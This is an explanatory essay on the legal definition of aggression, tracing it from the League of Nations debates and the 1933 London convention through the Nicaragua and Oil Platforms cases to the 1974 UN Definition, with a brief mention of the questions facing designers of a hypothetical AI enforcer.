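# How International Law Defines Aggression, and What That Implies for Rules an AI Would Enforce

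## What do "force", "armed attack" and "aggression" mean in international law?

In international law, aggression is the unlawful use of armed force by one state against another. Governments have tried since the 1920s to agree on which acts count as aggression. Lawyers now distinguish four terms that are often confused in everyday speech. *Use of force* is the broadest and covers all armed action between states that the UN Charter bans. An *armed attack* is force serious enough to give the victim a right of self-defence. An *act of aggression* is a state's unlawful use of armed force of the kind described in the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) (the "1974 Definition"). The *crime of aggression* is the offence of an individual leader who plans, prepares, starts or carries out a sufficiently serious act of aggression.

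Each term has different legal consequences. Force is illegal. An armed attack allows the victim to fight back, an act of aggression allows the UN Security Council to take measures against the responsible state, and the crime of aggression exposes presidents and generals to trial. Because the thresholds differ, a state can break the ban on force without giving its victim any right to strike back across the border, and much of the legal argument is about this possibility.

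### The three articles of the Charter

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the UN in 1945, prohibits members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. An earlier treaty, the Briand-Kellogg Pact of 1928, had banned only war. Because the Charter bans "force", a government cannot escape the ban by declining to call its operation a war.

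Article 51 contains the main exception. Members keep their "inherent right" of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. They must immediately report their defensive measures to the Council. Customary law also requires the defensive force to be necessary to respond to the attack and proportionate to it, although the article mentions neither condition.

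The other exception is action by the Council, a body of fifteen states. Under Article 39 it determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It may then make recommendations, order UN members to cut trade, communications and diplomatic ties (Article 41), or take military action (Article 42). Any one of the three findings allows these measures, so the Council can act against an invader without using the word "aggression".

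The Charter doesn't define "armed attack" or "aggression". The French text adds to the confusion by using *agression armée* for "armed attack". The General Assembly's 1974 Definition formally explains only the "act of aggression" in Article 39, not the "armed attack" in Article 51. The United States insisted on this during the drafting, and the Soviet Union agreed that the two notions were not identical. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a chapter of a scholarly commentary on the Charter, conclude that armed attack is the narrower notion, but that the difference is so small that people often overlook it. In practice, lawyers use the acts listed in the 1974 Definition, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, as a guide to both.

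The Charter does not address the guilt of individual leaders. Article 5 of the 1974 Definition does, but only for a "war of aggression", which it makes a crime against international peace. For aggression in general, it makes only the state responsible. Wilmshurst, in *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note for the UN, observes that this distinction made the text a controversial starting point when negotiators later drafted a crime of aggression for the International Criminal Court. The definition they agreed on in 2010 covers only a "manifest" violation of the Charter.

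### Treaty, custom and resolution

These rules come from sources of unequal weight. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary law binds states generally, and it arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. A General Assembly resolution is ordinarily only a recommendation, but a government's support for one can be evidence of what that government believes the law to be.

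All three mattered in *Nicaragua*, a case about American support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, decided it in 1986. The judges could not apply the Charter directly because of a reservation the United States had attached to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so they applied customary law and drew on Assembly resolutions to determine what that law was.

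The judges also held that a custom against force can exist even though states often use force, because practice need not be perfect. A state that appears to break the rule but justifies its conduct by appealing to an exception within it confirms the rule. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, states now invoke self-defence for almost every military operation they undertake on their own authority, so hardly anyone disputes the ban itself, and the disagreement is instead about what "armed attack" means.

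### How much force makes an armed attack?

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which constitute an armed attack, from less grave forms. It took examples of the less grave forms from a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, which says that states must not carry out armed reprisals, use force to settle a border dispute, or organise armed bands to enter another country. All of these acts can breach the ban on force, but not all of them entitle the victim to go to war.

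The Court distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their "scale and effects". It stated this test for a state that sends armed bands across a border. Their operation is an armed attack if it would have counted as one, rather than as a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. The Court gave no figure for casualties or damage and did not define a frontier incident. It said there now appeared to be general agreement on which acts can be armed attacks, a statement that Nolte and Randelzhofer find "fairly surprising" after so many failed attempts to define the term. In their view, the force must be relatively large in scale, sufficiently grave and substantial in its effect. For example, they say an armed border patrol that strays into a neighbour's territory may well be unlawful force without being an armed attack.

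The Court returned to the threshold in *Oil Platforms*, which arose from the "tanker war", a spillover from the Iran-Iraq War. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the US flag, and injured six of the crew. Three days later US destroyers attacked an Iranian oil complex. On 14 April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in international waters, and ten sailors were hurt. The United States responded four days later with Operation Praying Mantis, attacking two more oil complexes and destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft. The United States reported both operations to the Security Council as self-defence.

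The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected both claims, mostly because the evidence was insufficient. A state that claims self-defence has to prove that an armed attack took place and that the state it struck back at was responsible. For the tanker, the United States had no missile fragments and only one eyewitness, who gave a statement ten years after the event. For the warship, mines found nearby carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had been laying mines too. They did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could be large enough to count as an armed attack.

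That sentence is cautious, and the case did not depend on it. But it does suggest that the threshold is lower than the phrase "most grave" implies, since nobody died on the *Samuel B. Roberts* and the ship stayed afloat. The Court also found that the American response would not have qualified as self-defence anyway. The United States had complained to Iran many times about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, so the Court doubted that destroying them was necessary. It also considered Praying Mantis disproportionate to the damage to one ship.

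### The gap between force and armed attack

A state may thus suffer plainly illegal force and still have no right to respond with force on the other side's territory. Nolte and Randelzhofer admit that this looks counter-intuitive but defend it as what the Charter was meant to do. The victim can use force on its own soil, take non-violent measures, and ask the Security Council to step in, but it may not carry the fighting over the border, because small-scale exchanges of force tend to grow into large ones. Zweifach (2013), in *Plugging the Gap*, regards the same arrangement as a loophole that leaves a state open to violent assault with no lawful military recourse. The complaint has some merit, since the arrangement relies on the Council to act, and it might not.

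In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that other states may use force on a victim's behalf only against an armed attack, and only once the victim has declared itself attacked and asked for help. The Court expressly left open what the victim of lesser force may do for itself, apart from a reference to "proportionate counter-measures" that it did not explain. In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Bruno Simma argued that a state may meet low-level hostile military action with limited force of its own, but without help from allies and only under especially strict conditions of necessity, proportionality and immediacy. Some commentators agree with him, but according to Nolte and Randelzhofer, most states do not.

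The United States goes further than Simma, taking a position that would leave no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In a speech at US Cyber Command, Koh (2012), then legal adviser to the State Department, set out the American position that cyber operations can amount to a use of force under Article 2(4). Bitdefender quoted him as adding that deadly force has to pass "no threshold" to count as an armed attack. The Pentagon's law of war manual repeats the underlying view that self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, and Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* interprets this as a rejection of what the Court held in 1986.

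The two camps disagree mainly about how to contain violence, and less about how much of it is tolerable. On the American view, the requirements of necessity and proportionality contain it, because they permit only a small reply to a small attack. Nolte and Randelzhofer think proportionality is too indeterminate to guide a government during a border clash, and they prefer a threshold that keeps most clashes from spreading across the border. *Oil Platforms* gives their worry some support. The United States told the Security Council in 1988 that its actions were "necessary" and "proportionate", and a court found otherwise only fifteen years later. Newer weapons have made the threshold even harder to locate. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) reports that there are no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyberattack is equivalent to an armed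 attack.

### Adding small attacks together

A gravity threshold gives an aggressor a reason to keep each use of force below it, with a shelling one week and a raid the next. Some governments and scholars say that the victim may add the incidents up and treat the total as one armed attack. The United States argued along these lines in *Oil Platforms*, saying that a pattern of Iranian force had "added to the gravity of the specific attacks".

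The International Court of Justice has twice written as if several smaller incidents could together amount to an armed attack, but it has never found that they did. In *Nicaragua* it had too little information about a set of cross-border incursions to say whether they amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In *Oil Platforms* it examined each incident on the American list. One of the mined ships had not been flying the American flag, there was no persuasive evidence that Iranians had fired on US helicopters, and nothing showed that the mines were meant for American vessels in particular. The Court concluded that the incidents, "even taken cumulatively", did not amount to an armed attack. A state that relies on accumulation therefore has more to prove than one that relies on a single large attack, because it has to establish who was behind each incident and, to judge from this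 case, whom it was aimed at.

The opposite danger is that a government could save up old grievances and present them as an armed attack when it chooses, long after the last incident. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept that small attacks can in some circumstances add up to an armed attack, and they note growing openness to the idea. But they report that this danger has made states and scholars reluctant to accept particular claims.

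### One border raid, four categories

Suppose a dozen soldiers from one country cross a border at night on their government's orders, kill three soldiers at a guard post and go home.

This raid is a use of force. Article 2(4) sets no minimum number of deaths, so the raiding state has broken the law unless it has a justification.

Whether the raid is an armed attack is open to dispute. A short raid by a small party looks like a frontier incident, but this one was deliberate and had a military target, and the Court has declined to rule out that one strike on one warship could be enough. On the American view, the three deaths make it an armed attack. If it was not one, the victim's troops may still shoot at the raiders while they are on its territory, and its diplomats may go to the Security Council, but its air force may not bomb the raiders' barracks. Even if it was one, the victim may use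 force only to stop an attack, not to punish it. In June 1993 the United States fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters over a plot to kill former President Bush that April. Nolte and Randelzhofer reject the claim of self-defence because, two months later, there was no longer any attack to repel.

The 1974 Definition's list of acts of aggression includes attacks on another state's territory and attacks on its land forces, and the raid was both. The raiders also fired first, which Article 2 treats as *prima facie* evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that stands unless outweighed. But the same article lets the Security Council decide that the acts or their consequences were not of "sufficient gravity", and it might well decide that here, since three people died in a single night.

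Nobody is likely to stand trial for the crime of aggression. One raid is not a war of aggression, and its limited gravity and scale would make it hard to call a manifest violation of the Charter. If the raid turned out to be the start of an invasion, the answer could change in every category where there was doubt.

Some proposals for the long-term future would give a highly capable AI system (an AI enforcer) the power to detect and stop aggression between communities. Its designers would have to decide in advance how much force counts as aggression, whether several small attacks can be counted together, and what the victim may do in the meantime. States have so far left all three questions partly open.

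## Why did the definitions written between 1923 and 1933 fail to hold?

States founded the League of Nations after the First World War to keep the peace. Its constitution, the Covenant, obliged members to protect one another against aggression but did not define the word, and governments spent the next decade trying to define it. The definition they agreed on in 1933 was clear enough for the League to apply it within two weeks of an invasion. But it protected nobody, because the Soviet Union was the only great power to accept it and it did not oblige any state to act against an aggressor.

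### Six factors, then a presumption

In 1923 a League of Nations committee under Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician, concluded that nobody could draw up a satisfactory definition. It gave largely military reasons in its *Commentary on the Definition of a Case of Aggression*. Governments had once treated mobilisation or the crossing of a frontier as the sign of aggression. But mobilisation now began in factories and warehouses, long before anyone called up reservists, and a government could pass off much of it as trade or precaution. A crossed frontier also proved less than before. A small country might have to move its troops first, because it would lose if it waited for a larger enemy to mass its forces. And where two armies faced each other on a border, there might be no evidence of which had moved.

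The committee therefore left the League's Council "complete discretion" and gave it six factors to weigh:

- industrial and economic mobilisation
- secret military mobilisation
- an air, chemical or naval attack
- the presence of troops on the other side's territory
- refusal to withdraw behind a line set by the Council
- an aggressive policy, together with a refusal to submit the dispute to the Council or the international court

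The committee even thought that the real aggression might lie in how a government negotiated. Wars may well begin that way, but no government could have told from this list what it was forbidden to do.

The Geneva Protocol of 1924 was a draft treaty that would have made arbitration compulsory. Politis and Benes (1924), the Greek and Czechoslovak delegates who presented it, considered aggression easy to define in *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments*. An aggressor was any state that resorted to force in breach of its commitments. They thought it was harder to determine which state had done so, since each side in a war says that the other began it.

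They did not want to leave this to a vote in the Council. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single member could deprive the victim of help. If a majority was enough, states might have to join a costly action against a country they thought innocent. Article 10 of the Protocol therefore relied on presumptions. A state that went to war was presumptively the aggressor if it had also done any of the following:

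- refused peaceful settlement, or refused to accept the resulting decision
- broken provisional measures ordered by the Council
- ignored a ruling that the dispute concerned the other side's domestic affairs, without first taking the matter to the Council or the Assembly

Only a unanimous Council could overturn the presumption, so a single friendly government could no longer save an aggressor with its vote. If no presumption arose and the Council could not agree, it had to order an armistice, and the side that refused or broke the armistice was the aggressor. Under the Protocol, how a government responded to a peaceful way out therefore mattered much more than who fired first.

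Britain rejected the Protocol, and it never came into force.

### Chamberlain's objection

In September 1927 the League's Assembly declared all wars of aggression prohibited, again without defining them. According to Hansard (1927), the official record of Parliament, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told a member who asked about this on 16 November that such wars were easier to recognise than to define. The opposition leader, Ramsay MacDonald, pressed him again on 24 November. Under MacDonald's own test, which was close to that of the Protocol his government had supported, the aggressor was the side that refused arbitration or would not carry out the award.

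Chamberlain answered that any definition would be "a trap for the innocent and a sign-post for the guilty". He argued that rules fixed in advance, for circumstances nobody could foresee, might condemn the side everybody knew to be the victim, and that an aggressor who knew the test would take care to pass it. He cited the Italian jurist Vittorio Scialoja, who had remarked that an aggressor with a little diplomatic skill would get himself attacked.

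Chamberlain expected the League to identify the aggressor once it had the facts of a particular quarrel. His position therefore depended on trusting whoever made the decision, and the Soviet Union lacked that trust.

### Litvinov's draft

The Briand-Kellogg Pact of 1928 did not settle the argument. It defined neither war nor aggression, and some signatories attached their own reservations.

At the Geneva disarmament conference on 6 February 1933, France was asking for stronger obligations under the Pact, with sanctions against violators. Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked who would decide that a state had violated it. He said that the reservations came close to nullifying the Pact, because they left certain states free to act in whatever cases or regions they chose (League of Nations, *Thirty-First Meeting*, 1933). He also doubted that his country would get a fair hearing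 from judges who all came from capitalist states, most of which did not yet have normal relations with it. He invited the other delegates to imagine their own country as the only capitalist one in a socialist world, with a socialist tribunal ruling on its vital interests.

Litvinov's solution was to leave the judges as little to decide as possible. His draft listed five acts and defined the aggressor as the first state to commit any of them. It then listed justifications that no state could use, including bad government or revolution in the other country, unpaid debts, boycotts and frontier incidents. He considered the second list far more important. He argued that in most wars nobody seriously disputed who had attacked first, only whether the attacker had a good reason.

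### How the 1933 definition worked

A committee of seventeen states, chaired by Politis, revised the Soviet draft. *Report of the Committee on Security Questions* (Politis, 1933) explains the committee's text of 24 May 1933 clause by clause. The text worked in three steps.

The first step was to check the conduct of each side against five acts:

1. declaring war on another state
2. invading its territory with armed forces, with or without a declaration of war
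3. attacking its territory, vessels or aircraft with land, naval or air forces
4. blockading its coasts or ports
5. supporting armed bands that have invaded it, or refusing to act against them

Politis defined "territory" as territory over which a state actually exercised authority, so an invader could not argue that the land was rightfully its own. He also counted artillery or rifle fire across a border as an attack, even if no soldier crossed, and said the ships and aircraft could be civilian.

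The second step was to order the acts by time, so that the aggressor was the first state to commit any of them. An invaded state could therefore declare war or invade in return without becoming an aggressor. The rule was subject to agreements already in force between the parties, a reservation that mainly protected states that used force under the League's Covenant.

The third step ruled out excuses. No "political, military, economic or other considerations" could justify one of the five acts. The only defence was that the other side had committed one first. An annex gave examples of invalid excuses. Some concerned a country's internal condition, such as its political system, alleged defects in its administration, strikes, revolution or civil war. Others concerned its conduct abroad, such as harm to foreigners' interests, broken diplomatic relations, boycotts, financial disputes, and frontier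 incidents that did not amount to one of the five acts.

Norway's delegate had worried that such a list might make the conduct on it look acceptable, so a closing clause in the annex said that the text could never legitimize a breach of international law. A state with a genuine grievance could still seek a peaceful settlement or break off trade and diplomatic relations, but it could not use force.

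### The duty to act against armed bands

The committee's fifth act, support for armed bands, was not in Litvinov's draft and was much less mechanical to apply than the other four. A state could commit it by supporting bands that had formed on its territory and invaded a neighbour. It could also commit it by failing, after the invaded state asked for help, to take "all the measures in its power" on its own territory to deprive the bands of assistance and protection.

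The committee did not want every raid from foreign soil to count as aggression by the state it came from. Politis explained that a government might be unable to stop a band because the border region had difficult terrain or few inhabitants. Such a government was not responsible if it had done what it could. What it could have done would have to be judged case by case.

Even the strictest definition of the period therefore required someone to judge whether a state had committed one of its five acts. The committee could hardly have avoided this. If states had a duty to stop every armed band, weak governments that could not do so would have counted as aggressors. If only active support were banned, a strong government could have done nothing while fighters gathered on its border.

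### A rigid definition or an elastic one?

The Soviet delegation wanted the definition to be as rigid and automatic as possible. Politis gave the supporters' three reasons. States would know in advance which acts would get them treated as aggressors. The public and other governments could compare a state's conduct with the list even if no international body intervened. A body that did intervene would find it harder to shield an aggressor for political reasons without visibly breaking the rule.

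Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom preferred an elastic definition that would let an international body consider all the circumstances. Several delegates had already explained why on 10 March 1933, in the conference's Political Commission. Anthony Eden, for Britain, repeated Chamberlain's fear that a rigid test might identify the victim as the aggressor, and he quoted the 1923 committee's finding that no simple definition was possible. Germany's delegate thought disputes too complicated for fixed criteria. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that no definition would cover every way of using force, and that some acts on the Soviet list would not always be aggression. Japan's delegate asked whether anyone could identify an aggressor so mechanically.

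Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and China's delegate told the same meeting that the man in the street would see little use in a definition while actual aggression was "suffered to go on". Switzerland and Britain also belonged to the elastic camp, so it was not just a group of future aggressors.

The two camps worried about different things. Litvinov thought that the facts were usually plain and that aggressors escaped through their excuses. If he was right, a fixed list that allowed no excuses was the right remedy. The 1923 committee had thought the facts were obscure, and a list does little to help when nobody can establish who moved first. As a partial solution, Belgium proposed standing five-member commissions that would establish the facts of a border crisis but give no legal opinion. The committee adopted the idea unanimously, with minor changes, but a commission could investigate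 only when a government asked it to.

### Who accepted the definition?

The disarmament conference never adopted the text, so the Soviet Union took it to its neighbours. It signed three treaties in London on three successive days in July 1933, all listing the same five acts of aggression and carrying the same annex. Eight states signed the first, the League of Nations' *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933): Afghanistan, Estonia, Latvia, Persia, Poland, Romania, Turkey and the Soviet Union. The second added Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, and the third added Lithuania. Every signatory had ratified by the end of March 1934, and Finland joined the first treaty in January 1934, bringing the total to twelve states.

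The second treaty was open to every country, but Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States joined none of the three. Germany therefore never accepted the definition that prosecutors later used to judge its wars.

The London treaties also provided no way to apply or enforce the definition. They contained the definition and the annex, but no fact-finding commission, court, sanctions or promise to help a victim. Politis had pointed out that defining the aggressor and deciding how to respond were separate questions, and the treaties dealt only with the first.

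### Finland, 1939

On 30 November 1939 Soviet troops crossed the Finnish frontier while Soviet aircraft bombed Helsinki and Viipuri. Moscow justified the attack by accusing Finnish troops of armed provocations on the border and by saying that it had to secure Leningrad, a city of three and a half million people. It also denied being at war, since it had signed a friendship treaty with the "Democratic Republic of Finland", a government of Finnish communists that it had set up in a village near the frontier.

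Litvinov had rejected two of these arguments in 1933. His draft listed frontier incidents among the forbidden excuses, and in his speech he condemned states that extended their "line of self-defence well beyond [their] own frontiers".

The League of Nations (1939) replied on 14 December in an Assembly report that applied the London definition almost line by line. It found that the Soviet Union had been the first to invade and attack, the second and third acts listed in the definition. Article III excluded every political, military or economic excuse, and the annex excluded frontier incidents. The communist government was not the government of Finland in law or in fact, so a treaty with it changed nothing. The report noted that the Soviet Union had taken "a decisive part" in preparing the convention it was breaking. The Assembly condemned the attack, and the Council found the same day that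 the Soviet Union was no longer a member of the League.

The case does expose one weakness in the wording. The annex ruled out frontier incidents as an excuse for an attack only if they were not themselves one of the five acts. On 26 November Moscow had accused Finnish artillery of firing on Soviet soldiers at the village of Mainila. If that had been true, Finland might have been the first to commit one of the five acts, since shellfire across a border counted as an attack, the third act on the list. Scialoja had predicted something close to this, an aggressor arranging to look like the victim. The Assembly did not decide what had happened at Mainila, but it recorded that Finland had proposed a joint inquiry by the two countries' frontier commissioners, under a 1928 agreement, and that the Soviet government had not replied. In a less one-sided case, nobody could have applied a rule based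 on who acted first without a way to find out who had.

Otherwise the text worked as intended, giving a quick answer and ruling out the excuses it was written to exclude. But this was an easy test, because a great power had openly invaded a small neighbour. The Assembly also found breaches of the Covenant, the Briand-Kellogg Pact and the two countries' own non-aggression treaty, so it could have condemned the invasion without the London definition.

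The Assembly left enforcement to individual members, appealing to them to give Finland material and humanitarian help but letting each decide what to send. Ireland's delegate, Cremins (1939), reported to Dublin in *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* that the Finns cared less about expelling the Soviet Union than about "positive aid". He listed Switzerland, China, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states among those that abstained in the Assembly. The Scandinavian countries abstained on anything connected with sanctions, and Belgium and the Netherlands said they were not agreeing to collective action. All three Baltic states had accepted the 1933 definition, so they almost certainly understood what it meant. Finland fought on until March 1940 and then ceded territory to make peace.

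### Nuremberg and San Francisco

The definition reappeared at the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders. In his opening speech on 21 November 1945, the chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, conceded that the lack of a definition of a war of aggression was perhaps a weakness of the tribunal's charter. He called the London convention one of the most authoritative sources on the subject and proposed a test based on it. He left out naval blockade without explanation and added that a state could use force to help another that had suffered aggression, which the 1933 text did not mention. He said that each of the wars the defendants had begun was unambiguously aggressive by this test. The judges convicted Nazi leaders of crimes against peace the following year.

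A few months before Jackson spoke, however, the states drafting the UN Charter in San Francisco had rejected proposals to define aggression in it, as Wilmshurst recounts. Joseph Paul-Boncour of France, who reported for the committee concerned, explained that modern methods of warfare made it very difficult to define every case, and that the Security Council might take acts missing from an incomplete list less seriously. The drafters left the Security Council to decide whether aggression had occurred, much as Cecil's committee had wanted the League's Council to do in 1923.

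## How did the United Nations agree on a definition in 1974, and what does it say?

The UN Charter does not define aggression, and the General Assembly did not adopt a definition until 14 December 1974. To reach agreement, the Soviet Union, the Western powers and a group of mostly smaller states each gave up something they wanted. On some points, they agreed only on wording that each could interpret in its own way.

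### Seventeen years without a text

In November 1950, a few months after the Korean War began, the Soviet Union proposed a list of aggressive acts much like its draft of 1933. The UN General Assembly sent this to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. According to the Assembly's procedural history, the Commission decided in 1951 to look for a general formula instead of a list, but failed to find one. The Commission's rapporteur, Jean Spiropoulos, held that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition".

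The Assembly disagreed, and on 31 January 1952 it declared a definition both "possible and desirable". By the end of 1957 it had set up three committees. The first, with fifteen members, met in 1953 and decided not to vote on any of the drafts before it. The second, with nineteen members, met from 8 October to 9 November 1956 and adopted nothing. During those weeks Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising. The third committee only had to advise when the Assembly should take up the question again. It met in 1959, 1962 and 1965 and postponed the matter each time.

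In September 1967 the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to treat the definition as urgent. On 18 December the Assembly created a fourth committee, the Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression. According to the founding resolution in the United Nations' *Report of Special Committee* (1968), the committee's thirty-five member states were supposed to represent the world's regions and main legal systems. The committee held one session a year until 1974.

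### The three drafts of 1969

Western governments took part reluctantly. Britain's Lord Caradon had called a definition "undesirable, unacceptable and unnecessary", according to *A Proposed Definition of Aggression* by Benjamin Ferencz, an American who had prosecuted Nazi war criminals at Nuremberg and was lobbying the delegates to compromise. In 1969 Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada, Italy and Japan nevertheless submitted their own draft, which competed with a Soviet draft and one from thirteen smaller and middle-sized states, including Mexico, Yugoslavia, Ghana, Iran and Cyprus.

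The United Nations' *Report of Special Committee* (1969) reproduces all three. They differed on four main points.

| Dispute | Soviet draft | Thirteen-power draft | Six-power draft | Wording of 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List or general formula | Formula and list | Formula and list | Formula, with a list of examples | Formula (Article 1), seven acts (Article 3), list left open (Article 4) |
| First use or intent | First use | First use | Intent: five forbidden purposes | First use is "prima facie evidence", but the Council may weigh "other relevant circumstances" (Article 2) |
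| Armed bands | Sending them is "indirect aggression" | Not on the list, and no right of self-defence against the state behind them | Organising, supporting or directing them is on the list | "Sending" them, or "substantial involvement", if the violence is grave enough (Article 3(g)) |
| The Security Council's freedom | May add acts to the list | Keeps its "powers and duties" under the Charter | Applies the term "when appropriate" | May clear the first user of force and may add acts (Articles 2 and 4) |

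All three drafts combined a formula with a list of acts, so the debate had largely shifted since 1951 to how firmly the list should bind the Council. Some delegates feared that the Soviet draft would force the Council to name an aggressor whenever a state committed a listed act. Others replied that a definition the Council could ignore was worthless, since it was illogical to accept one "and then to authorize non-compliance".

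The dispute over first use was harder to resolve. Supporters of a first-use test argued that the Charter makes self-defence depend on who attacked first, and that a definition without this test would justify preventive war. Opponents argued that if first use alone determined the aggressor, a state that was fired on once across its border could respond with its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, and still not count as the aggressor.

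The six powers wanted the Council to consider what the attacker was trying to achieve, such as taking territory or changing a government. Critics answered that aggressors always claim a legitimate goal, and that a list of forbidden purposes would encourage invasions for purposes not on it. They also said a state could launch a nuclear attack and then claim it was a mistake. The objection about unlisted purposes was fairly weak, because the last purpose on the six-power list, to "inflict harm or obtain concessions of any sort", would have covered nearly all deliberate attacks.

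The thirteen powers worried that governments would use a raid by armed bands as a pretext for war, while the Western side thought that armed subversion was replacing open attack. According to Wilmshurst's note for the UN General Assembly, the negotiators agreed once they narrowed the clause to "sending" armed bands and dropped organising and supporting them.

### Agreement by consensus

In the 1971 debate summarised in the United Nations' *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1971), several delegates were prepared to adopt a definition by majority vote. They argued that such a definition could still influence public opinion, and some called the search for consent from all five permanent members of the Security Council "obstructive and undemocratic". Others doubted that a definition would be any use if one of those members opposed it. The Special Committee chose consensus, so no clause could go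 forward while an important group of states still objected to it.

Relations between the superpowers were improving by then, and the International Commission of Jurists (1973), a lawyers' organisation, called the moment "an ideal opportunity" for a definition. At the last session, in March and April 1974, the Committee divided the articles among small negotiating teams that worked through the day and sometimes at night. It adopted the text without a vote on 12 April. Ferencz, who attended, describes the meeting in *Aggression Defined by Consensus*.

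### What the eight articles say

**Article 1** defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against the "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another State", or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. The wording follows Article 2(4) of the Charter but leaves out threats of force and adds "sovereignty", a word the thirteen powers had wanted. The article ends with "as set out in this Definition", which the American delegate took to mean that not every illegal use of force is aggression.

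A note in the article says that "State" includes countries that others do not recognise or that are not UN members. The six powers had tried to cover such countries by extending the definition to any "political entity" behind an agreed boundary or demarcation line, at a time when Germany, Korea and Vietnam were divided. One objection was that this term also describes an opposition party.

**Article 2** is the first-use rule, which treats the state that uses force first as the aggressor or presumes that it is. Unlike in 1933, the first use of force "in contravention of the Charter" is only *prima facie* evidence of aggression. The Security Council may set that evidence aside in light of other relevant circumstances, including that the acts were not serious enough.

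The words "in contravention of the Charter" limit the presumption to force that is already unlawful. The Soviet delegate insisted on them because the article might otherwise condemn a state for something the Charter allowed. France's delegate thought they let an aggressor judge its own case. He had a point, because a government that claims self-defence is denying that it broke the Charter, so the presumption is least useful in the cases where governments most often disagree.

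**Article 3** lists seven acts, which count "regardless of a declaration of war":

- (a) invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it as a result, however briefly, or annexing it by force
- (b) bombarding its territory or using any weapons against it
- (c) blockading its ports or coasts
- (d) attacking its land, sea or air forces, or its "marine and air fleets"
- (e) keeping troops in a host country in breach of the agreement that let them in, or after that agreement has ended
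- (f) letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third
- (g) sending armed bands or mercenaries whose violence is as grave as the other acts, or being substantially involved in it

The first four acts are much the same as those on the 1933 list. The 1974 definition omits declarations of war, the first item on that list, because states hardly ever made them any more. The act in (e) came from the six-power draft. Bulgaria's delegate disliked (f) because it produces two aggressors in one conflict and could make it harder to identify the one mainly to blame.

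Under Article 3, seven listed acts "qualify as" aggression subject to Article 2, so the Security Council can still decide that a particular invasion or blockade was not aggression. Romania's delegate would have preferred the firmer word "constitute". Britain's delegate called the seven acts "merely typical examples".

Under Article 4, only the Council can add acts to the list. Japan's delegate suggested that the list might be too short and mentioned the massing of combat-ready troops as a relevant sign of aggression. A state that massed troops in this way would not be an aggressor under Article 4 unless the Council said so.

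**Article 5** has three parts. The first says that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression. This resembles the 1933 rule against excuses but is weaker, because the 1933 rule applied to five specific acts. Here, nobody can tell whether an act was "aggression" without first settling whether the Charter allowed it and which circumstances were relevant. Britain's delegate thought the sentence was perhaps only a truism. Romania's delegate valued it more, as a bar on excuses based on the victim's internal or foreign policy.

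The second part separates a "war of aggression", which is a crime, from "aggression", which gives rise to "international responsibility". The Soviet, Yugoslav and Mexican delegates saw no basis for the distinction. The Yugoslav delegate pointed out that, read literally, the wording could mean that aggression short of war is no crime and that a war of aggression creates no responsibility. Japan's delegate defended the distinction, saying that a lesser act of aggression made only the state responsible and that individual guilt should be left for later study. Spain's delegate noted that the text never defined a war of aggression.

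The third part denies legal recognition to any territory or special advantage that a state gains by aggression.

**Articles 6 to 8** are saving clauses, which keep the Definition from accidentally changing other rules. Under Article 6, the Definition neither enlarges nor reduces the Charter's scope, including its provisions on lawful force. The thirteen powers had wanted to spell those provisions out. Their draft allowed self-defence only against an armed attack, required it to be proportionate, and let regional organisations use force only if the Council had decided on it. Article 6 replaced all of this with one sentence and did not settle the disagreements. Colombia's delegate said at the adoption that force by a regional security body, such as the Organization of American States, would not be aggression. Yugoslavia's delegate rejected any reading that let regional organisations use force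 without UN authorisation.

Article 7 protects the right of peoples under colonial and racist regimes to struggle for self-determination, but does not specify whether they may use armed force. Article 8 requires each provision to be read in the context of the others, so a government cannot rely on the list in Article 3 while ignoring the Council's discretion in Article 2.

The resolution containing the Definition (United Nations, 1974) recommends that the Security Council take it into account "as appropriate" and "as guidance", so the Council is free to ignore it.

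### Disputes moved out of the text

A footnote to the Definition cites two other documents, where the negotiators had recorded points they could not settle in the articles.

The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on the Question of Defining Aggression* (1974) contains four explanatory notes. The first says that "any weapons" in Article 3(b) makes no distinction between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet draft had put nuclear, bacteriological and chemical weapons first in its list of acts, while other states thought the kind of weapon was irrelevant. The second note links the ban on excuses in Article 5 to the principle that no state may intervene in another's affairs. The third says that the words "international responsibility" are used "without prejudice to the scope of this term", which means that the delegates had agreed on the phrase but not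 on what it covered.

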